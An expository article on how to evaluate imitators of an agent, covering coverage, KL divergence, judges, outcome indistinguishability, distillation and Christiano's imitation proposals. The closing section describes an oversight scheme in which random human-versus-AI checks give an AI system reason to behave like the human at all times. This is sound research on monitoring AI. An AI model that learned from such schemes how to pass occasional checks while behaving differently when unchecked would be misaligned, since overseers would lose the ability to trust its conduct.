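A smaller coverage profile is better, despite the name. If $G$ copies the agent exactly, the noisy imitator scores 0 for every $N$ above 100, because it produces each of the agent's outputs at least 1/100 as often as the agent does. Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed.

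| Imitator | KL divergence (nats) | Best judge's advantage, one output | Agent's outputs made at least 1,000 times too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin in place of the 70/30 agent | 0.082 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gives a 1%-likely output one time in a million | 0.082 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Never gives a 1%-likely output | infinite | 0.01 | 1% |
| Produces noise 99% of the time | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0 |

Coverage uses the same ratio $P/Q$ as KL divergence. The divergence is the average of its logarithm over the agent's outputs, and the coverage profile records how often that logarithm is at least $\ln N$. A low average leaves little room for extreme values, and Chen and colleagues proved that

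$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

For a divergence of 0.082 nats and $N = 1{,}000$, the limit is 1.4%, close to the 1% in the table's second row. A small total variation distance also guarantees good coverage. If the imitator makes a set of outputs at least $N$ times too rare, a judge can answer "agent" whenever one of them appears, which gives an advantage of at least $(1 - 1/N)$ times their share of the agent's outputs. The table's last row shows that good coverage guarantees neither a low divergence nor a small distance.

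Coverage is most useful for long outputs. In the realizable case, Chen and colleagues bounded the coverage of a model that minimises log loss on its training records, and the bound does not explicitly depend on output length. They also showed that KL divergence can grow in proportion to length, even for a simple class of models. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence rose with sequence length, while coverage hardly changed.

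In the same task, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage better predicted whether at least one of $N$ attempts would succeed. Chen and colleagues also tested a tournament that compares saved versions of a model with one another, which chose better versions for this purpose than selecting the one with the lowest divergence. A developer who will filter the outputs therefore has a reason to look beyond log loss, while someone who will use the imitator's first output needs a different guarantee.

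### Judges who start from genuine text

The noisy imitator improves greatly if someone else writes the opening. Given a genuine opening $x$, its continuation depends on the odds that $G$, rather than the noise, produced $x$. Suppose $G$ gives each genuine letter a probability of about 1/2, while the noise is uniform over 26 letters and a space. Each genuine letter then multiplies the odds in favour of $G$ by 13.5. The odds start at 99 to 1 against, and ten letters bring them to about two billion to one in favour. The first few letters of a text are harder to predict than this, but a genuine sentence is more than enough to make $G$ the far likelier source. Theis and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why such a model could still fill in missing parts of a picture well.

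*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies judges who receive the opening of one of the agent's documents and the next $k$ tokens, which come either from the same document or from the imitator. Such a judge can use the opening, so it is stronger than one who sees only the new tokens. For example, a judge who knows the previous answer can distinguish the coin-tossing imitator from the alternating agent with an advantage of 0.5 after a single new answer.

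The judge's advantage is an average over every position in the document at which the opening could end. With documents of $n$ tokens, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{\frac{k}{2n} D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)},$$

where the divergence covers whole documents. What matters is now the divergence per token. If it is 0.01 nats, no judge who sees ten tokens can have an advantage above 0.22, however long the document is. For these judges, the noisy imitator is nearly perfect. It produces noise only at the very start of a text, and the start is a tiny part of the average.

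This bound still depends on the KL divergence, which nobody knows for a human writer. Cao and Vempala's main result avoids that problem by comparing the log losses of two imitators. Both losses include the agent's entropy, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

### Turning a judge into a better imitator

Their proof develops an idea of Andrew Yao's. In 1982 Yao showed that anyone who can tell a sequence of bits from coin tosses can also predict one of the bits better than chance. Suppose a judge can tell $k$ genuine bits from coin tosses with an advantage of $a$. Replacing the genuine bits with coin tosses one at a time, starting with the last, removes this advantage, so at least one replacement reduces it by at least $a/k$. To predict the bit at that position, a predictor takes the genuine bits before it, adds a coin toss as a guess and more coin tosses for the later bits,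 and shows the judge the whole sequence. It keeps the guess if the judge answers "genuine" and reverses it otherwise. The prediction is right with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + a/k$, which is 52% for ten bits and an advantage of 0.2.

Cao and Vempala prove a similar result for any imitator, with log loss in place of the share of correct predictions. If a judge has an advantage of $\alpha$, the improved imitator takes every continuation that the judge would flag as the original imitator's, multiplies its probability by $e^{-\alpha}$, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

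The agent says "no" 30% of the time and the coin-tosser 50%, so a judge that flags "no" has an advantage of 0.2. The improved imitator multiplies the 0.5 probability of "no" by $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$, which gives 0.409. After rescaling, "no" has a probability of 0.45 and "yes" 0.55. This step cuts the KL divergence from 0.082 to 0.047 nats. The same judge now has an advantage of 0.15, and using it for a second step lowers the probability of "no" to 0.41 and the divergence to below 0.03 nats.

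The improvement is guaranteed for any judge and any agent. Let the judge flag a share $a$ of the agent's outputs and a share $b$ of the imitator's, so that $\alpha = b - a$. The probabilities sum to $Z = 1 - b(1 - e^{-\alpha})$ before rescaling, and the divergence falls by

$$-\alpha a - \ln Z \;\ge\; -\alpha a + b\,(1 - e^{-\alpha}) \;\ge\; \alpha(b-a) - \tfrac{1}{2} b \alpha^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2.$$

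The steps use $-\ln Z \ge 1 - Z$, $1 - e^{-\alpha} \ge \alpha - \alpha^2/2$, and $b \le 1$. In the example, the guaranteed fall is 0.02 nats and the actual fall is 0.035 nats.

A document contains many blocks of $k$ tokens, and they overlap, so the imitator cannot adjust them all independently. Cao and Vempala sort them by starting position. For blocks of ten tokens, one group starts at tokens 1, 11, 21 and so on, another at tokens 2, 12, 22 and so on, and there are ten groups in all. The judge's overall advantage is an average over the groups, so it must be at least $\alpha$ in one of them. That group contains at least $n/2k$ blocks, and adjusting all of them lowers the divergence by at least $\alpha^2 n/4k$. The log loss per token therefore falls by at least

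$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}.$$

### Why nobody has to find the judge

Adversarial training also uses a judge to improve an imitator, but someone has to build the judge first, whereas Cao and Vempala's argument requires only that one could exist. They consider recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Such a network can contain both an imitator and a judge, so it can carry out the adjustment itself.

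Suppose an imitator has the lowest log loss of any network of a certain size. If some small judge that reads windows of $k$ tokens had an advantage above $\varepsilon$ against it, a slightly larger network could include that judge and lower the loss by more than $\varepsilon^2/4k$ nats per token. So if no slightly larger network lowers the loss by that much, no small judge has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the threshold is 0.00025 nats per token.

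An imitator that chooses evenly from 27 characters has a loss of $\ln 27 = 3.3$ nats per character, and no loss can fall below zero. As the network grows, its loss can therefore fall by 0.00025 at most about 13,000 times. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, so the chance that the next size up brings an improvement this large is at most 10%.

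The theorem follows. With probability at least 0.9, a developer who minimises log loss at only two sizes obtains an imitator against which no judge in the stated class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The class contains every judge that is itself a recurrent network of limited size and running time and looks at $k$ tokens after a genuine opening. If $\ell$ is the size limit for judges, the imitator needs a number of nodes proportional to

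$$\frac{k^2(\ell + k)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

which does not depend on the length of the documents. To keep the number this low, Cao and Vempala had to reuse the network's running summary. A simpler construction would have roughly doubled the network at every step.

For example, if a small network could check each line of a calculation, an imitator trained on correct calculations would have to produce correct lines nearly as often as its source, at least in windows of $k$ tokens, even if nobody had written the checker.

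### How much the theorem promises in practice

The "slightly larger" network has only slightly more nodes, but to rescale the probabilities it has to go through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens. With 27 characters and windows of ten, it may need about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as many steps as the smaller network for each character it writes. A developer who trains a somewhat bigger model and sees almost no improvement therefore cannot conclude that judges would fail, because the comparison requires the bigger model to have that much more time.

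Each further step multiplies the running time, so the guaranteed running time of the final imitator is exponential in about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. Cao and Vempala think exponential running time is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as numbers followed by their prime factors, which are easy to check but apparently hard to complete.

The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the network with the lowest possible loss. In practice developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps and may stop at one with higher loss. The loss is an average over everything the agent might write, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents are enough to estimate it. Their networks are recurrent, whereas most current language models are transformers.

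Even where all the assumptions hold, the judge sees only one window at a time. Cao and Vempala present the independence from document length as an answer to accumulating errors, but each window begins after text that the agent wrote, and an imitator working alone must continue from its own text. Small differences can also add up across windows, as they do for the 69/31 imitator over thousands of answers.

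The result is best read as an explanation of why training on the next token alone can produce text that is coherent over longer stretches. Any incoherence that a simple check could find can also be used to lower the loss. The result does not show that any particular model's text is coherent.

### Probabilities that nobody can refute

So far the judge has examined the imitator's outputs, but in many uses people want the probabilities themselves, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Each patient has only one outcome, so nobody can compare the stated probability with a frequency for that patient. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging such predictions by the outcomes they would generate.

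The test begins with a person $x$ drawn at random from the population. The judge sees the person's record with an outcome $o$, which is either what really happened or the result of a random draw with the predicted probability $\tilde p(x)$. The judge may toss coins, as *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) specifies. The predictor passes if, for every judge $A$ in a chosen class,

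$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x, o_{\text{real}}) = 1] - \Pr[A(x, o_{\text{drawn}}) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

A predictor can pass even if its probabilities differ from the true ones. For the clerk who decides by telephone, a predictor that assigns 70% to every form will pass if the judges have only the forms. Dwork and colleagues make the same point about limits on computing power. If the outcomes follow a fixed rule that no feasible judge can work out, a predictor that treats them as random will pass. They acknowledge that this is worrying, because someone can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose.

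How much a judge can find also depends on its access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival, and they distinguish four levels:

- The board sees patients and outcomes, but no predictions.
- The board also sees the predicted probability for each of those patients.
- The board can ask the program for predictions about any patient, including invented ones.
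- The board can read the program's code.

A judge can detect much more when it sees the predictions. Suppose half of a clerk's customers have a 90% chance of a refund and the other half 50%, and the predictor swaps these probabilities. A judge who cannot tell the two groups apart from the forms cannot detect the error, because the overall refund rate is 70% in both cases. If the judge also sees the predictions, it can flag every refund with a prediction of 90% and every refusal with a prediction of 50%. These make up 70% of the outcomes drawn from the predictions and 30% of the real ones, so the judge's advantage is 0.4.

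Dwork and colleagues proved that passing the test at this second level is essentially the same as multi-calibration, an idea from research on fair algorithms. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of an outcome have that outcome. Multi-calibration requires this both overall and within each of a large collection of groups. Cao and Vempala cite several proofs that minimising a loss tends to produce multi-calibrated predictions, which agrees with their own result for text.

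The method for building a predictor that passes also resembles theirs. One starts with any predictor and looks for a judge that succeeds against it. The judge's verdicts show which predictions are too high or too low, and correcting them brings the predictor measurably closer to the true probabilities. This can happen only a limited number of times, so the process ends with a predictor that no judge in the class can refute.

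If the judges cannot query the program, the predictor needs to be only $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as the judges, up to a constant factor, however complicated the real process is. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is 100. In cryptography, too, an imitation usually need not be much more complex than the judges it has to fool.

A judge can detect more if it can query the predictor. Dwork and colleagues constructed questions of increasing difficulty, where the answer to each is easy to check using answers to slightly easier ones. A judge with little computing power can therefore ask the predictor the easier questions and use the replies to check its answers to the harder ones. To pass, the predictor must correctly answer even the hardest questions, which the judge could not solve alone. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of counting patterns in networks is correct, no predictor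 comparable in size to the judges can pass.

An audit that includes queries is therefore much more demanding than one based on past predictions. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of the risk-scoring programs that US courts often use should at least be able to query the program, and that a file of its past scores is not enough.

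## When producing realistic outputs is easier than predicting them

A system that predicts an agent's outputs may need abilities that the agent never used. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit's name in the last chapter has to solve the case. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take this example from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and use it to question the view that a model trained on log loss can learn only what went into producing its data.

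Yudkowsky made a similar argument about language models in 2023, in response to people who thought a system trained on human text could never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

1. Training pushes a language model to give a high probability to the next token, whatever the text.
2. Some text is easy to write but hard to predict, such as a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes.
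3. The writer can choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right meets the product first, so it has to factor it.
4. Predicting such text well therefore takes more ability than writing it did, and a model can go on lowering its loss after it has reached its authors' level.

For small numbers the difference is modest. A writer who picks the primes 6841 and 7919 needs one multiplication to get 54,173,879. Finding those primes by dividing 54,173,879 by each prime in turn takes nearly 900 attempts. A laptop can still multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method could factor the product on existing computers in a feasible time.

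Yudkowsky's other example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that looks random. A writer can hash a sentence and print the hash followed by the sentence. A predictor that sees the hash first has to work out the sentence from it, and for a good hash function the only known way is to guess sentences and hash each one.

He also had more ordinary text in mind. The author of a news story only has to report what happened that day, while a predictor would have to foresee it. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting exactly which mistake someone will make requires detailed knowledge of that person.

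### Writing a line and completing one

Cao and Vempala make the factoring example precise. Their agent writes lines of $n$ characters, each containing a number $m$ followed by its prime factors $p_1$ and $p_2$, which are random primes of $n/4$ digits. They assume, as is common in cryptography, that no efficient program can factor more than 1% of such products once the primes are long enough.

A simple program can imitate this agent exactly. It draws random numbers until it has two primes, multiplies them and prints the line. This is fast because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring. The program's lines have the same distribution as the agent's, so no judge can tell them apart better than by guessing.

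However, an efficient language model that writes from left to right has a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the agent once the lines are long enough. Anyone could use such a model as a factoring program by typing the beginning of a line, letting the model complete it many times and multiplying out each answer to check it. By assumption, this works for at most 1% of the agent's numbers. For the other 99%, the model's completions are almost never right, so the agent could have written almost none of the model's lines about those numbers.

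The model fails even when it chose $m$ itself, because a standard language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far. Once it has written $m$, it is in the same position as if someone else had supplied the number. If the model can write private notes first, it can in principle choose two primes there, multiply them and then print the line, but the notes do not help it factor a number that someone else supplied.

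A judge who lets the imitator begin may therefore miss the problem. Suppose a model has memorised a million correct lines and recites one at random each time. A judge who sees only one line can't fault it. After 2,000 lines, there is an 86% chance that it has repeated at least one. But a judge who gives it the start of one of the agent's lines and asks for the rest will almost certainly expose it on the first attempt.

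This judge only has to multiply the factors in the answer and check whether the product is $m$. The agent always passes and an efficient imitator passes at most 1% of the time, so the judge's advantage is at least 0.99. An imitator can easily fool a judge who checks only that the answer contains two numbers of the right length.

Yudkowsky contrasted prediction with the training of a GAN, whose generator can choose a sentence first and hash it afterwards. That contrast holds only if the generator produces both the hash and the sentence. If the judge supplies the hash, the generator has to work out the sentence from it, as a predictor does.

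The failure to factor also raises the log loss, but perhaps not noticeably. If the primes have 150 digits and the imitator gives all ten options equal probability at each digit, its loss on the first factor is $150 \times \ln 10 \approx 345$ nats, and it can find the second by division. If one such line appears per million tokens of text, this adds about 0.0003 nats per token to the average. A model can therefore have an excellent log loss on ordinary text and still fail on every line of this kind.

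### Outputs that are easy to imitate and impossible to predict

Pseudorandom outputs are easy to imitate but hard to predict. An agent might be a generator that expands a key of 128 coin tosses into a million bits. If the generator is good, no efficient predictor can guess any bit with noticeably more than 50% accuracy.

An imitator of this agent can toss a coin a million times, and no efficient judge will tell the two apart. The imitator's log loss is still very high, because its KL divergence is 999,872 bits.

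Finzi and colleagues prove a related result about how much of a sequence remains unpredictable to an observer with limited computing time. A generator that expands $k$ random bits into $n$ raises this quantity by more than

$$n - k - n\varepsilon - c,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest advantage that an efficient judge has against the generator and $c$ is a constant. For 128 bits expanded into a million, the increase is close to a million bits, although the expansion itself involves no chance.

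Unlike in the factoring case, the text here contains no way to check the answer. The agent could provide one by printing its key, which would not change the work it does to generate the bits. If it printed the key after the million bits, a judge could run the generator on the key and compare the results. The coin-tossing imitator would then fail, because it could not find a key that matched its bits. If the agent printed the key first, a predictor could run the generator itself and get every later bit right.

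| What the agent writes | Completing it from the first part | How a judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two large primes, then their product | Easy | Multiply the primes |
| A product, then its two large prime factors | Infeasible | Multiply the factors |
| A hash, then the original text | Infeasible unless the text is easy to guess | Hash the text |
| Pseudorandom bits, then the key | Infeasible | Run the generator on the key |
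| Pseudorandom bits without the key | Coin tosses are good enough | No feasible way |

### What trained models learn

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) tested the factoring example in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, using a model the size of GPT-2 Medium. They trained one copy on equations that gave two primes below 100,000 and then their product, and a second copy on the same equations backwards, starting with the product. A perfect predictor would have a total loss of 17.64 nats per equation in either direction, because the only uncertainty is which primes the equation contains.

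The forward model's total loss was 22.2 nats, and the backward model's was about 30. The forward model predicted the primes as well as possible and lost 4.55 nats on the multiplication. A perfect predictor would know the larger prime after reading the product, but the backward model lost 8.41 nats on that prime, barely less than the 8.98 lost by a predictor that had not seen the product, so it had not learned to factor. Once it had also read the larger prime, it lost only 0.02 nats on the smaller one, because it had learned to divide.

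An ordinary program can factor numbers of this size with fewer than 10,000 trial divisions, so this model's failure to learn the task doesn't show that the task is infeasible. Reading direction also matters much less in ordinary text. For English, the backward model's loss was only 0.76% higher than the forward model's.

A model can learn a step needed for prediction even if the agent never performed it, as long as the step is feasible. Finzi and colleagues wrote a program that generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of the probabilities that one symbol would follow another. They showed a model the sequence and part of the table. The program always used the full table, so it never had to estimate anything. The model learned to use the probabilities it could see and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence.

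In a harder experiment, the program applied a simple rule several times to a row of 32 bits, and the model had to predict the result with $h$ of the original bits hidden. The models could reach the best possible loss, but the computation required grew exponentially with $h$. These results support Yudkowsky's claim that a predictor can acquire abilities that the process that generated its data lacked. They also suggest that this happens only when the predictor has enough computation to acquire them.

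### Is prediction harder than being human?

Yudkowsky stated his conclusion more strongly, calling it a mathematical truth that language models are trained on a harder task than being a human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that training on human text does not limit models to human ability, but he thought this comparison was confused. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. Comparing the two tasks makes sense only if we specify how well each has to be done.

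Predicting internet text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting one's senses well enough to live a normal life, but Kulveit found that comparison uninformative. If the standard for text is GPT-4's actual performance, the two tasks are hard to rank, since a human and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to reject the idea that a system trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote the text. He accepted that the broader comparison would be false. Kulveit's objection was fair because Yudkowsky's original wording did make that comparison, but the narrower claim doesn't depend on the comparison.

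Kulveit also argued that we can infer little about what a system will learn from what a perfect score would require. Nobody concludes that people who try to predict lottery numbers are developing the ability to do so. Similarly, learning to predict a person's random slips would be a poor use of a model's limited resources. The most efficient way for the model to predict systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that causes them, in which case it works much as the person does.

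Another participant in the debate imagined a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a trained system that wins a third of its games has done no better than random guessing. To find out how capable a trained predictor is, someone has to measure its actual loss and check which predictions it gets right.

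### People and language models at next-token prediction

Yudkowsky's narrower claim already had some experimental support. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models that are now several generations old. Sixty people read passages from web pages and guessed each next token, learning the right answer after every guess. They were right 29% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

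Part of the gap may have come from the format, because people are not used to predicting fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably, though this also removed many rare names that models predict better than people do. They cite a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues in which 50 people together scored 28% on a podcast transcript and GPT-2 scored 36%.

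Comparing log losses was harder, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed 54 people the real next token alongside one generated by the smallest GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The human log loss they calculated from the answers was worse than the small GPT-2's. This estimate is rough, because it rests on 120 passages and assumes that everyone has the same expectations. Participants could also choose from only 11 probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing.

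Later evidence points the same way but is mostly indirect. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reviews studies of reading times. People read predictable words faster, so a model whose word predictions match people's should also predict where they slow down. Until about 2022, models with a better log loss also predicted reading times better. Since then, models with a better log loss have predicted them worse.

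Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Many readers would not know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and models predict such names much better than people do. Models can also recall earlier parts of a text almost perfectly. In direct comparisons using texts with repeated passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predicted them less accurately. Reading times alone would be weaker evidence, because people may slow down for reasons other than surprise.

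Early language models such as GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, but people wrote more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a good predictor must give suitable probabilities to all of them. GPT-2 would have had a better log loss than a person on a stranger's web page, but a judge reading new pages by both would more easily have taken the person's for human writing.

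## When the imitator cannot do everything the agent does

Judges and strictly proper scores both rank an exact copy of the agent highest, but many imitators can't become exact copies. A robot may be slower than a person, and a small language model may lack the capacity to match a large one. The measures then rank the imperfect imitators differently, and several measures rank a useless imitator highest.

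### A robot that should fail every time

Christiano's main argument on Arbital against the copycat uses a case of this kind. A human stacks blocks for a robot to imitate. In 95% of attempts the human finishes in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures. The robot's owner would want it to stack slowly, but Christiano claimed that under many natural definitions of "best", the best imitation is to fail every time.

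Suppose the robot fails with probability $f$ and otherwise stacks slowly. Failure is the only output it shares with the human, so its agreement rate is $0.05f$ and is highest when it always fails. The table gives the agreement rate and three other measures, with $P$ for the human and $Q$ for the robot.

| Robot fails | Agreement rate | $D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ (nats) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Best judge's advantage, one attempt |
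|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| 5% of the time | 0.25% | infinite | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% of the time | 2.5% | infinite | 0.879 | 0.95 |
| Always | 5% | 3.0 | 0.855 | 0.95 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAN training minimises when the judge is ideal, falls steadily as the robot fails more often. The KL divergence from robot to human is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the human never does. Both measures therefore support Christiano's claim.

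Total variation distance does not distinguish between robots that fail at least 5% of the time, because the best judge has the same advantage, 0.95, against all of them. Over $n$ attempts, the advantage is still the same against all of them, $1 - 0.05^n$, because only an unbroken run of failures leaves any doubt about who produced it.

Log loss cannot rank the robots, because it depends on the KL divergence from human to robot. That divergence is infinite for every $f$, since the human often stacks quickly and the robot never does. If the robot stacked quickly once in a million attempts, its log loss would be finite, at 13.12 nats if it failed the rest of the time and 13.27 nats if it failed 5% of the time, so the robot that almost always failed would again score slightly better.

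Christiano's claim is therefore right for most of these measures, but not all. The robot that always stacks does not rank first on any of them, and it ranks last on total variation distance.

### Spreading out or narrowing down

Minimising KL divergence in one direction or the other leads a limited imitator to opposite errors. Suppose a driver often meets a tree in the middle of a track. Half the time she steers about 10 degrees left and half the time about 10 degrees right, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on each side. The imitator can only draw its steering angles from a single bell curve, whose centre and width it can adjust.

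Log loss is lowest when the bell curve has the same average and spread as the driver's angles. Her average is straight ahead, so the imitator centres its curve on the tree, with a standard deviation of about 10 degrees. Minimising the reverse KL divergence instead gives a narrow curve on one side of the tree.

| Imitator's steering | $D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$ (nats) | $D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P)$ (nats) | Within 5 degrees of straight ahead | Best judge's advantage |
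|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve centred on the tree | 1.6 | 18 | 38% | 0.76 |
| Narrow curve to the right | 99 | 0.69 | almost never | 0.50 |

The forward divergence, $D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$, averages over what the agent does. It heavily penalises making any of the agent's common outputs very rare, but hardly penalises adding outputs the agent would never produce. The reverse divergence, $D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$, averages over what the imitator does, so it penalises outputs the agent would never produce but ignores whatever the imitator leaves out. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) calls the two kinds of behaviour mode-covering and mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates them with a two-peaked agent and a one-peaked imitator, like the driver and the bell curve.

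A passenger would choose the narrow curve, although it never passes the tree on the left. But a narrow curve makes the block-stacking robot fail every time, because failing is the only thing the robot can do that the human also does.

Developers cannot always choose the direction of the divergence. The reverse divergence depends on the probability the agent would have given to each of the imitator's outputs, and nobody knows those probabilities when the agent is a human. Developers have them in distillation, where a small language model learns to imitate a large one.

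*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two directions of the divergence lead to the same result if the small model has enough capacity and training finds the optimum. Neither condition usually holds for language models. Under the forward divergence, a small model must use capacity to match the large model's many rare tokens. Recent methods increasingly use the reverse divergence because it has performed better in practice.

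The advantage of the reverse direction is modest and depends on the setting. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a matched comparison on mathematical problems in which the reverse direction scored 2.45 points higher on average than the forward direction. But in one setting of that comparison, the small model's predictions became very concentrated and its responses much longer. The survey also cites a study in which smoothing both models' probabilities reversed the ranking of the two directions.

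Reverse KL does not always make an imitator less varied than the agent. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL as the agent's distribution approaches a uniform one, and then makes the imitator more varied than the agent. That analysis covers an extreme case, and the paper's experiments with large language models showed no such increase on average.

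### Comparing only the features that matter

All of the measures in the block-stacking table treat a slow stack and a collapsed pile as equally different from a quick stack. Someone who does not care about speed can leave it out of the comparison, so that slow and quick stacks count as the same output. The robot that fails 5% of the time is then an exact copy of the human.

A less drastic option is to count some differences as smaller than others. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 when one stacks quickly and the other slowly, and 1 when one stacks and the other fails. If the human's and robot's random choices are paired to make the average penalty as small as possible, it is 0.095 for the robot that fails 5% of the time and 0.95 for the one that always fails. The robot that never fails gets 0.145, because it does not reproduce the human's failures.

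jessicat (2016), in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, suggested building such preferences into the imitator's score. One suggestion was to add a second proper scoring rule to the usual one, for instance a rule that rewards matching particular averages. The sum of two proper rules is also proper, so an exact copy still does best, and the addition mainly affects which imperfect imitators score well.

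Another of jessicat's suggestions was to match only certain averages. For example, if a human answers questions with numbers, a predictor could fit a bell curve to the answers and draw from it, which would reproduce their average and spread. The car that steers at the tree matches the average and spread of the driver's steering angles, but the comparison goes wrong because it leaves out whether the car hits anything.

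The best-known method of this type is Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's apprenticeship learning, from 2004. It describes behaviour by a list of features $\phi$, such as a game's score or the number of collisions, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights $w$. If $\mu$ stands for the average value of each feature, the difference in expected reward between agent and imitator is

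$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{agent}} - \mu_{\text{imitator}}).$$

When the averages match, this is zero whatever the weights are, so nobody has to discover the true reward.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes the procedure as a contest between the imitator and a judge. In each round the judge finds a weighted sum of features that separates the human from every strategy the imitator has tried so far. The imitator then searches for a strategy that scores well on that sum. The judge has to consider all the earlier strategies, because otherwise the two could keep repeating the same moves. At the end, the imitator chooses at random among its strategies, in proportions that prevent the judge from telling it apart from the human.

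The guarantee assumes that the imitator can maximise any weighted sum of features as well as the human can. In Christiano's example of this assumption failing, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the imitator cannot learn to do. The judge may settle on the rule that any player who collects a star is human. An imitator trained against this rule will keep trying to get stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

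The same thing can happen with the blocks. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers agents that the imitator cannot copy, and aims for a policy that performs well under every reward function in a chosen class. Suppose the class contains one reward for any completed stack and another for a quick stack. The robot falls short of the human by $f - 0.05$ on the first reward and by 0.95 on the second. Its worst shortfall is therefore 0.95 for every $f$, so a robot that never completes a stack does as well by this standard as one that always does. If the class contains only the reward for a completed stack, the robot does best by never failing.

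Choosing the features therefore means knowing in advance which of the agent's abilities the imitator does not need. jessicat was also unsure whether selective comparison is safe, because the system might act dangerously wherever it stops acting as a human would.

### Asking the agent to meet the imitator halfway

Christiano proposed changing the agent's behaviour instead of the measure. In the star game, the human can find out which behaviour lets the judge recognise a human player and stop doing it. Once the human no longer collects stars, the judge has to look for another difference, and the process repeats until the imitator can match everything the judge notices. The human who stacks blocks can slow down to ten seconds per stack, and the robot can then copy the demonstrations exactly.

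*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a game with three players. The human tries to look like the AI system while always completing the task, and the AI system tries to look like the human. The judge, another AI system, tries to tell them apart and can recognise whether the task has been completed. If the AI system becomes indistinguishable from the human, it must be completing the task.

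The game fails only if the judge can divide all the ways of completing the task into two groups, with the following properties:

- The human cannot learn to use any method that the judge labels "AI".
- The AI system cannot learn to use any method that the judge labels "human".

If a judge labels quick stacks "human" and slow stacks "AI", the robot can still learn to stack, because the human can also stack slowly. But if the human can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the judge can always tell them apart, so this method cannot teach the robot to move, even though both are able to. Christiano described what the method can achieve as the "intersection" of the two sets of abilities, and noted that it may be much weaker than either.

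The judge's rule also has to be simple enough for the human to understand, or the judge's feedback has to be detailed enough for the human to learn by trial and error. Even someone who understands the rule may find it hard to move through a game as a machine does. Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help, for example by letting the human steer a character with instructions such as "move to point X".

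To save labour, he imagined playing the game only occasionally once the system was in use, with the AI taking most actions unchecked. Sometimes the whole system would pause before acting. The human, without seeing the AI's proposed action, would then work out another that achieved the same purpose and might pass as the AI's. The judge would guess which action was whose, and the AI would gain a point if the guess was wrong and lose one if it was right. Since any decision might be checked, the AI would have a reason to act like the human every time.

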